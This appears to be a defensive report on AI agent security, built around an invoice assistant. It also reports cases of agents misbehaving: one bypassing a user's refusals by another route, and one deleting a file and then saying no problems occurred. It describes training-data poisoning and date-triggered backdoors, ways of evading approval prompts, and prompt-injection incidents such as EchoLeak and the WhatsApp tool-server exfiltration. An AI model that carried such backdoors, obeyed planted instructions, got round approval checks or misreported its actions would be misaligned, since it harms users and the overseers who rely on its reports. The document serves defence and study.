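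A supplier who sends five invoices a month produces 60 cases a year. Even if every one became a poisoned example, it would take more than 12 years to reach 750. A member of staff who can edit the archive could add 750 false cases in an afternoon. The threat model should therefore probably give more weight to write access to the archive than to hostile suppliers.

The figure of 750 comes from one kind of backdoor in one small model, so it is not a safety limit. Simpler behaviours may need fewer examples. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative.

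Retraining can also spread a bad behavior after the attacker has stopped. Suppose the assistant skips the contract check in 50 cases this month, and staff correct the payment date in 10 of them without noticing the missing check. Next month's training set then contains 10 new examples of skipping the check, all from the company's own work. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and Pallakonda used a fixed dataset for each model, so they don't measure how fast the behavior would spread through repeated retraining.

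Public products face a similar risk from users' ratings. Developers often train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. Souly and colleagues mention earlier research that planted backdoors through such ratings. An attacker with many accounts could approve bad answers that contain a trigger, so developers need to limit how much each account can contribute.

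The fixed-count results are also a reason for the invoice company to limit each supplier by number of examples rather than by percentage. Under a 5% limit, one supplier could provide 1,000 examples in a training set of 20,000, which is above the threshold in the password experiment. A cap of 50 cases per supplier would not rise as the archive grows. The company could also train only on fields that a person has checked, and leave out the text of emails where the model can learn the task without it. It should record the supplier, the person who made the correction and the date for each example, so that it can find the related cases if somebody later discovers a fraud.

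### Model files: loading, signing and bills of materials

The invoice company got its original model from an outside developer, so it also depends on data and files that it never controlled. The most immediate danger comes from model files saved in pickle, a Python format that contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can run any command, so opening the file can start an attacker's program before anyone asks the model a question. The Safetensors format prevents this because it stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The company should also read any program code that comes with a model before running it.

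A safe format doesn't prevent someone from changing the weights. An attacker who takes over the developer's account on a download site could replace them with a backdoored version that has the same name and size. A digital signature protects against this. The developer computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. The company computes the hash of the file it received and uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if even one number in the file has changed since the developer signed it.

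The signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not what the model will do. The attacker in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment is the publisher, who could sign the backdoored model with a valid key.

| What went wrong | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The download site swapped the weights | Yes |
| An impostor published a model under a similar name | Only if the company already knows the real developer's key |
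| A thief stole the developer's private key | No |
| The signed file runs harmful code on loading | No |
| The developer trained a backdoor into the model | No |
| Poisoned web pages got into the developer's training data | No |

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it might name the original model, the datasets and their versions, the training code and any later fine-tuning, with a hash for each file. It is mainly useful when researchers find that a dataset was poisoned, because a company can then look up which of its models used that dataset. But an entry like "web crawl, December 2025" is too vague to help anyone find 250 bad pages, and a dishonest publisher can leave things out.

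For its own monthly versions, the invoice company can extend the list to include the individual cases in each training run. It should also sign each new version when training ends and configure the server to load only signed versions.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary capability tests are poor at finding backdoors. In the experiment with harmful commands, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, and clean ones averaged 58.3%. The agents that uploaded passwords behaved normally until the date reached 2026, so a buyer who tested them with a 2025 date would have seen almost nothing wrong. A company can repeat its tests with other dates, names and file paths, but it can't try every possible trigger.

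Pallakonda and colleagues compared four ways of detecting their own attack. Standard tests of safety and alignment did not separate the poisoned models from the clean ones. The other three methods worked, but each needs something different:

| Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls |
| Make the model's choices more random and look for malicious calls | The weights, and a way to recognise a malicious call |
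| Compare the weights with those of a clean model trained the same way | The original model and the publisher's training recipe |

Few buyers will have the publisher's recipe, so comparing weights is more realistic for sites that host models. Making a model's choices more random can reveal poisoning because a poisoned model then sometimes makes the malicious call without its trigger. At one setting, a model did this in 1.28% of conversations. After an extra round of training that penalised these untriggered calls, the rate was 0.66%, though the margins of error overlap. An attacker who expects this test may be able to make it less effective.

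The checker for tool calls is the most practical of the three. A small, fast classifier screens every call. A language model then reads the conversation behind the most suspicious ones and decides whether the user's request justifies them. Together, they caught every malicious call in a set of 10,007 calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. For an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day, that would be about 17 false alarms, compared with about 164 from the fast classifier alone.

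All the malicious calls in that test were the same command, an upload to a fixed address, so the perfect score shows only that the checker recognises this command in many conversations. A backdoor in the invoice assistant could be much harder to detect. Uploading passwords is suspicious whatever the user asked for, but a payment to a real supplier for goods that never arrived looks like any other payment. The checker would need delivery records to catch it, and those are in neither the tool call nor the conversation.

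## Experiments, usage data and interviews on human approval

Several of the defences described so far rely on a person to decide the hardest cases. The invoice assistant with data labels still sends every change of bank details to the clerk, and Meta's Rule of Two calls for human approval when an agent has all three risky properties. How much protection this adds depends on how people respond when an agent asks for permission.

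### From proposal to record

The approval path has six steps. The agent proposes an action, the system determines whether to request approval, a screen shows the request, a person judges it, the software acts, and a log records what happened.

Users rarely see how the system decides whether to ask. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more selective pattern, in which the system first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends any remaining actions to a person. The rules depend on whether anyone could undo the action and how much damage it could do. The invoice company might forbid payments to suppliers with no record, allow small payments that match an order, and send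 everything else to the clerk.

Approval is a real control only if a condition holds at each step:

| Step | What has to be true | How it could fail for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes an action | The agent has no way around the approval path | A forgotten tool can edit supplier records directly |
| The system decides whether to ask | Harmful actions reach a person | A fraudulent payment is just under the limit |
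| The screen shows the request | It states the true effect | It says "typo correction" and leaves out the new account number |
| The clerk judges it | The clerk has the time, knowledge and freedom to refuse | Sixty requests are waiting and the bank's deadline is in ten minutes |
| The software acts | It runs exactly what the clerk approved | The account number changes after the approval |
| The log keeps a record | Staff can compare what the clerk saw with what ran | The log contains only the word "approved" |

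An approver's freedom to refuse is easy to overlook. If a manager complains about every late payment, the clerk can reject a payment but risks a complaint for doing so.

The conditions also multiply. Suppose $r$ is the share of harmful actions that reach a person, $d$ the share of those that the screen describes properly, $j$ the share of those that the person refuses, and $e$ the share of refusals that the software enforces. If a badly described request always gets through, then

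$$\text{share of harmful actions stopped}=r\times d\times j\times e$$

With $r=0.9$, $d=0.8$, $j=0.7$ and $e=0.95$, approval stops about 48% of harmful actions, although no single step looks terrible.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on the person's judgement and reported it in the August 2026 announcement that also included the Trajectory Labs evaluation. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

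Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two objected, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either auto mode or the testers could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, which raises the rate from 89.0% for auto mode alone to only 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They therefore mostly objected to commands that auto mode would have blocked anyway, although the six commands that only the testers refused are too few to explain why.

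The refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

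Because each tester saw only one planted prompt, the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads everything, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company would pick better reviewers in the first case and redesign the work in the second.

The testers were not working on their own code, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose own files are at risk, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The clerk gets fewer requests, all about payments, and checking them is part of the job. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for the clerk, but it is good evidence that people don't always read the requests they are asked to approve.

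Anthropic also chose the comparison and sells the product that won it. The tester study gives no false-alarm figures for either side, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* relays earlier figures from Anthropic that partly fill this gap. On real traffic, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions and missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

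### Independent comment and real sessions

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, especially for prompt injection. In his example, a project's test instructions call for a helper package that secretly sends out data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

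No other research group appears to have repeated the tester experiment. There is some outside evidence about the classifier. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack it for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

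This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so if the software flags harmless sessions more often in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode will look safer than it is.

In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to judge requests from an agent that has already tried several actions the classifier flagged as dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

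### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the figure as 93% in March. It is tempting to conclude that hardly anyone reads the prompts, but the rate alone doesn't show this. If $h$ is the share of requests that deserve refusal, $c$ the share of those that people refuse, and $f$ the share of acceptable requests that people refuse anyway, then

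$$\text{refusal rate}=hc+(1-h)f$$

A refusal rate alone doesn't show how accurate a reviewer is. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses 3%. If 1% are bad, a reviewer who catches a tenth of them and refuses 2.9% of the good ones also refuses about 3% overall. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad, as Anthropic did in the tester study. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have started making better requests.

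Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do engage with plans rather than approve them all. But a plan usually comes up before the work starts, when changing course is easy, and a user can reject it merely because they prefer another approach. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show that users would notice an attack in a plan.

Settings files provide stronger evidence that people want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can delete or upload files as easily as the command line. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules, since they would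 let commands skip the classifier.

### What developers say about their own approvals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, late 2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how they handle requests for seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets such as passwords. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

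Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were barely more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers can inspect code afterwards, but a command may read a password file without changing any code. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show each changed line before and after, reviewed four of the riskier types of action more closely before approving them.

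Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible explanation is that experienced users watch the agent as it works and pay less attention to the approval prompts. Of all the developers, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. The difference probably doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

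The survey relies on self-reports. Also, approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. The sample isn't representative either. Wu and colleagues removed about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too fast, and two-thirds of the remaining developers lived in North America.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three-quarters paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected.

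Time pressure had the opposite effect. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing the agent produced. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat them as proof of what a user wants. Otherwise, a system that learned from the clerk's past approvals could make a permanent rule out of a month of rushed approvals.

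In the interviews, one person refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had set. Users often want an agent to look for an alternative, so Salerno and colleagues suggest separate ways to say "don't do this" and "don't pursue this at all". For example, if the clerk rejects a new account number, the assistant shouldn't be able to add the same account as a second supplier.

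In the survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds. This preference makes sense for avoiding accidental damage to files, but less so for preventing data theft, because an agent that has read a secret may be able to send it out later in an action that looks harmless.

### Habituation and automation bias

Researchers found similar habits well before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to the permissions that apps requested and often didn't understand them. Other studies they cite show that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, which found that varying a warning's appearance reduces habituation. Approval screens could also vary their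 appearance, but that wouldn't help a person who can't tell what the command does.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion instead of checking it. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first request of the day. If the assistant has been right about bank details for a year, the clerk has good reason to expect it to be right this morning. Research cited by Wu and colleagues shows that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as most clerks and developers are.

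Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. In Wu and colleagues' summary of her argument, people also get less practice at catching failures as failures become rarer. A more reliable assistant might therefore make the clerk worse at noticing the occasional fraud, even while reducing total errors.

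Sending the clerk fewer requests may reduce fatigue, but it doesn't counter automation bias, because it gives the clerk no reason to doubt a confident explanation. To counter that bias, the clerk needs evidence that doesn't come from the assistant.

### Rules that users write in advance

One way to reduce the number of requests is to let people set rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions.

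One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed eight of the actions and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant to decide. The last group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model decided what to ask | User wrote rules |
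|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less after adjustment than those who decided every action. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which left the decision for later. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Even for private information, which no assigned task required, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

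It isn't clear why these participants approved more when asked. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk by setting rules, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. Those still answering may also have been the more permissive participants, because people who chose "never" saw no requests in that category. This can't fully explain the result, because the group blocked less even when Yan counted the automatic blocks. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a system protects them.

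Yan recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, which weakened the random assignment, but the result was similar in the original sample. The day was also simulated, with no real money or data, and overreach is a milder problem than fraud. For instance, nearly everyone approved a call to confirm the flight, but many travellers might welcome such a call.

Participants who decided on every action in Yan's experiment refused about 60% of the overreaching ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The two groups did different tasks, but the gap has some plausible explanations. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, each described in plain language, and had grounds to refuse seven of them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's participants probably looked harder because they had more reason to expect something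 wrong.

### Commands that hide their effects

Even a careful person can't spot a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or having flaws that could let them do so. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Six reports involved both.

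A typical approval prompt shows a command but not its effect. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Building a program can also run code from an outside package, which might read the user's private keys while the prompt shows only the build command. This is close to Willison's example. Neither a person nor a classifier can know what a command does if the relevant code is in a file they haven't read.

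Approvals can also cover more than people realise. In one prompt that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's Codex asks to replace a word in one file. One option is to approve and stop being asked about that editing command. A user who picks it just to change one word could also allow later edits to other files.

The 290 reports don't show how often approval fails, because people post when a prompt fails to prevent damage but not when it succeeds, and many users who lose a file never report it. An agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed its work. The reports do show that closer attention would not have prevented all of the damage, because some users couldn't have told from the prompt what the action would do.

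### Fewer and clearer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer may be approving everything, so the extra requests may not make the system safer. The paper models this effect but doesn't test it on people. As a rough illustration with Anthropic's figures, a guard that sends half of all dangerous actions to a fresh reviewer stops $0.5\times 17\%=8.5\%$ of them, while one that sends them all to a tired reviewer stops 5%. Both guards miss more than 90% of dangerous actions, so cutting the number of requests isn't enough on its own.

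Yan's results suggest that a company should reduce approval requests by using rules that decide cases without asking a person. For the invoice assistant, "never pay an account that isn't in the supplier's record" is such a rule, while "ask about unusual payments" still leaves the decision to a person. The rules can also be narrower than Yan's four categories. For example, a company might allow repeat payments that match an order and continue to ask about payments to new suppliers.

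The remaining approval requests should show what the action would do. For a change of bank details, the clerk's screen could show the old and new account numbers, the sender's address, the payments already due to that supplier, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Ordinary code, not the assistant, should supply these facts, as with the sender's address in the data injection example. Agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable even without an attacker. In one of the file reports, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward said that no problems had occurred.

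A company that tries a new approval screen should test whether it changes decisions, and could copy the design used in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). The study divides 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gives each person 12 decisions. Two of the screens contain identical facts, listed by time on one and grouped by their combined consequences on the other. Any difference in decisions between those two must therefore come from the arrangement or from chance.

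### Reviewing plans and finished work

Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people think about that decision. It also lets the user catch a misunderstanding early, which, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, was the most common reason for intervening. But the agent data injection tests showed that a sound plan can still run on false values. For example, a clerk who approves "update the supplier's account number from the invoice" hasn't checked that the number on the invoice belongs to the supplier.

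Zhong and colleagues move the review to the end of the work. Their software, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. While the agent works, YoloFS asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision, so the user could reject them, but the test doesn't show that a tired user would.

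The invoice assistant already has something similar, because it schedules payments up to thirty days ahead. The clerk could review a day's payments together before any money leaves, with new payees and changed accounts listed first. The order and grouping matter because a batch of two hundred identical-looking lines would bring the fatigue back.

### Second approvers and separate channels

A second approver helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently refuses a share $c$ of the bad requests, and either can stop one, the pair stops

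$$1-(1-c)^2$$

This gives 96% with $c=0.8$, but only about 25% with the testers' 13.6%. Real pairs will usually do worse than the formula, because both people see the same misleading screen and each may assume the other has checked. Giving the second person a different job, such as comparing the request with the signed contract, would be better.

Confirmation through a separate channel goes further because it brings in evidence from outside the system. Calling the supplier on a number already on file can expose a fraud that isn't visible on screen. The call can fail if the thief has already changed that number, so the company has to protect contact details as carefully as account numbers. Because calls take time, the company should reserve them for changes that could redirect a lot of money. None of the experiments described here tested such calls, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

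Attackers may try to wear down or mislead approvers, a risk that OWASP lists under T10, T15 and ASI09. Approval therefore shouldn't be the only control on an irreversible action.

### Planted requests and exact approvals

A company can test its own reviewers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a bad request that the software will never carry out. This measures the share of bad requests that reviewers refuse, which can't be learned from an approval rate alone. Small tests leave a lot of doubt. A reviewer who refuses all 20 planted requests could still have a true miss rate of about 14%, by the same calculation as for the 720 Trajectory Labs attempts.

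Planted requests may also improve attention, because the clerk knows that some requests are bad. They can backfire if managers use them to punish people, or if the clerk starts treating every odd request as a test. Planted requests should resemble the frauds the company fears, because a clerk who spots a €9 million payment to an unknown company may still miss a changed digit in a familiar supplier's account number.

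The last condition, that the software runs exactly what the person approved, doesn't depend on anyone's attention. When the clerk accepts a request, the approval system can store the action, every parameter, the relevant version of the supplier's record and an expiry time, and sign them together. The payment system runs the action once, and only if the signature is valid and every value still matches. A changed amount, a second attempt or an expired approval sends the request back to the clerk.

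For the invoice assistant, "every parameter" has to include the bank account, even though the payment request names only the supplier. Suppose the clerk approves €12,000 on the 3rd and somebody changes the supplier's account on the 10th. The payment on the 30th then goes to an account the clerk didn't approve. If the approval covers the account number, the change cancels the approval and the clerk has to review the payment again.

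Exact approvals also make the log more useful. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited their agents' actions, while 58% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted lasting records or audit logs. If a record holds the screen as the clerk saw it, the signed values, the time of the decision and the action that ran, an investigator can tell whether the clerk overlooked a visible warning or was never shown one.

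## Attacks and failures observed in systems in use

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works, but not how often attackers try it. To find that out, researchers have searched the public web for planted instructions and examined the tools and add-ons that people install in their agents. Companies also publish accounts of specific flaws and, more rarely, of attacks with victims.

### Instructions planted on web pages

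In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which reports a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a web archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Software first picked out pages containing phrases known from such attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches came from harmless pages, such as articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the text fitted the rest of the page or looked out of place. People reviewed what was left.

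Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible line telling an AI to change its tone. Others were meant to make AI systems recommend a business or to keep them off the site. The malicious ones were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files, and Google found little sophistication in them. Detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

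The 32% rise is in text on pages and doesn't show that any AI system read the text, obeyed it or harmed anyone. Google gives no absolute count, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If one snapshot had 2.2 billion pages and a later one had 2.9 billion, a constant rate of injections per page would produce a 32% rise.

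In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as instructions meant for an AI. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, but on only 285 hosts.

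The difference between pages and hosts affects how to interpret the 32% rise in Google's detections. One site had the same instruction on 540 pages. When the owner of a large site adds one line to every page, a single person's change causes a jump in detections. A few such sites could account for much of the rise.

After adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the resulting 15,387 injections by purpose. Some injections have more than one purpose.

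| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators wrote roughly four-fifths of the injections themselves, and much of this text seems meant to keep AI crawlers away from their content. The first row includes 157 injections with destructive commands, such as deleting a database table. These injections and those meant to steal data mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records.

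The researchers tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format kept the page's structure, which partly shows which text belongs to the article and which was in a hidden field.

Both searches relied on known phrases, so they were better at finding clumsy injections than careful ones. They also covered only the public web. The invoice assistant gets its outside text by email, and searches of the web can't count injections in private mailboxes.

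### Tool servers

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard launched in November 2024 for connecting language models to other software. A developer writes a tool server, a program that offers one or more tools, and lists it in a public registry. A company that installs someone else's server lets that person's text into its agent's input, starting with the tool descriptions.

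*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) studied 67,057 servers in six registries. The registries checked ownership so weakly that an attacker could take over a server people already trusted. Li and Gao's scanner identified 833 servers with vulnerable code and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Only the suspicious descriptions are possible evidence of an attacker, and some of them may just be badly written.

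*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers 14,353 servers. The researchers examined the code without running it, and they describe their findings as risk indicators, not verified exploits. In public code, they found a few passwords or keys that still appeared to work, and they reported these privately. About half of the servers had no stars, the bookmarks that users give to projects they like, so a scan that counts every server equally may reveal little about the servers people use.

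In the same census, 41% of servers had published more than one version. A company might review a server in March and be running different code by June. The company can prevent this by pinning the version so that updates wait for a review.

Testing a live server gives better evidence that a flaw is real. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, did this in July 2026, when more than 21,000 server instances were visible on the internet. Padilla confirmed 640 of them as production servers, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. The 640 servers also offered 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls.

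Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for controlling access, but some of those may use another kind of login or be public on purpose. Of the confirmed servers, 41.6% disappeared within three days. Padilla takes this as a sign that people deploy servers quickly and without a security review, but it could also mean that many were short experiments with nothing valuable on them.

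### Skills, and why scanners disagree

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a particular task. Claude Code introduced skills in late 2025, and within months marketplaces listed tens of thousands of them.

Estimates of how many agent skills are dangerous differ widely. *Context Matters* (2026) gives the share of skills reported as suspicious as 46.8% on the marketplace ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. It also cites a study of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had a security vulnerability. But *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed only 157 (0.16%) as malicious from their behaviour.

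Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. A skill that handles passwords carelessly is vulnerable, while one that steals them is malicious, and a scanner may flag both along with many harmless skills. If $M$ is the share of skills that are malicious and $F$ the share that the scanner flags, then

$$\text{share of flagged skills that are malicious}\le\frac{M}{F}$$

With $M=0.16\%$, at most 2.7% of the flagged skills are malicious if $F=6\%$, and at most 0.34% if $F=46.8\%$. These results are only illustrative, because the inputs come from different collections and 157 is probably an undercount. They show that a scanner could catch every malicious skill and still be wrong about most of the skills it flags.

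Security companies decide what counts as a detection, may not report their false alarms, and often sell the remedy, which is a reason to give less weight to the detection figures they publish.

Scans can also miss dangerous skills that have already been removed. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), the study of 31,132 skills, left out 7,353 because their code was no longer online. Marketplaces and users tend to remove malicious skills once they notice them, so the remaining skills may look safer than the full set.

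The confirmed cases are the most useful for a threat model because they show what attackers do. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the activity in the set of 157 malicious skills, so the number of skills overstates the number of attackers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. In 607 of them, an ordinary-looking task required the user or agent to install a fake extra component first. Criminals have long used similar tricks with software packages. A few skills rewrote the agent's identity or goals, which is an attack more specific to agents.

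Marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The count doesn't measure how many people had installed them or lost anything as a result.

### Five flaws that entered by different routes

Accounts of individual products show which trust boundary failed, but not how often such failures occur. Researchers found the first four flaws in this table by testing, and criminals exploited the fifth.

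| System | Entry point | Boundary crossed | Missing control | Fix | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | An email from any outside address | From outside text to internal data, and from there out of the company | A rule stopping outside text from directing the use of internal data | Microsoft repaired its own service | None known |
| WhatsApp tool server (2025) | A second, untrusted tool server | From one server's text to another server's data | Separation between servers | No single patch, but users can keep servers apart | None, a demonstration |
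| Manus (2026) | An email | From email text to running code | A reliable check before the code ran | The flaw no longer works | None, a demonstration |
| Three companies' coding agents (2026) | A public bug report | From public text to an automated job with credentials | Fewer privileges while reading public text | All three companies released mitigations | None, a demonstration |
| Instagram account recovery (2026) | A support request | From a stranger to somebody else's account | A check that the email address belonged to the account | Meta switched the tool off and cancelled the reset links | Up to 20,225 people |

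**EchoLeak.** Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs extracted data from Copilot. They sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search could return that email along with company documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put internal data into a web request, which the employee's browser made automatically.

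Microsoft had defences at several of these steps. A classifier looked for injections, Copilot removed links to outside sites, and the browser accepted images only from approved addresses. The researchers found a gap in each. Their email got past the classifier because it read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI. Searches for known phrases, like the ones run on Common Crawl, would probably have missed it too.

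Multiplying the failure rates of such defences wrongly treats them as independent, because an attacker can work on one defence until it fails and then move on to the next. According to Ravia, an email from outside the company should never have been able to direct the model to internal data. FIDES enforces much the same rule through its labels.

According to Ravia, no setting available to customers would have prevented the attack. Customers didn't have to install a fix. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory from the following year, describes another command-injection flaw in the same product, also already fixed, that could disclose information.

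**The WhatsApp demonstration.** WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones, but an agent connected to a user's account receives them in readable form. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which an untrusted tool server gets an agent to send out the user's message history, which the agent can access through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. This is another confused deputy attack, because the untrusted server uses the agent's access to WhatsApp and doesn't need to break the encryption.

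The invoice company could miss this danger if it reviews each server separately. If it tries an unfamiliar server, it should connect that server to an agent that has no access to contracts or supplier records.

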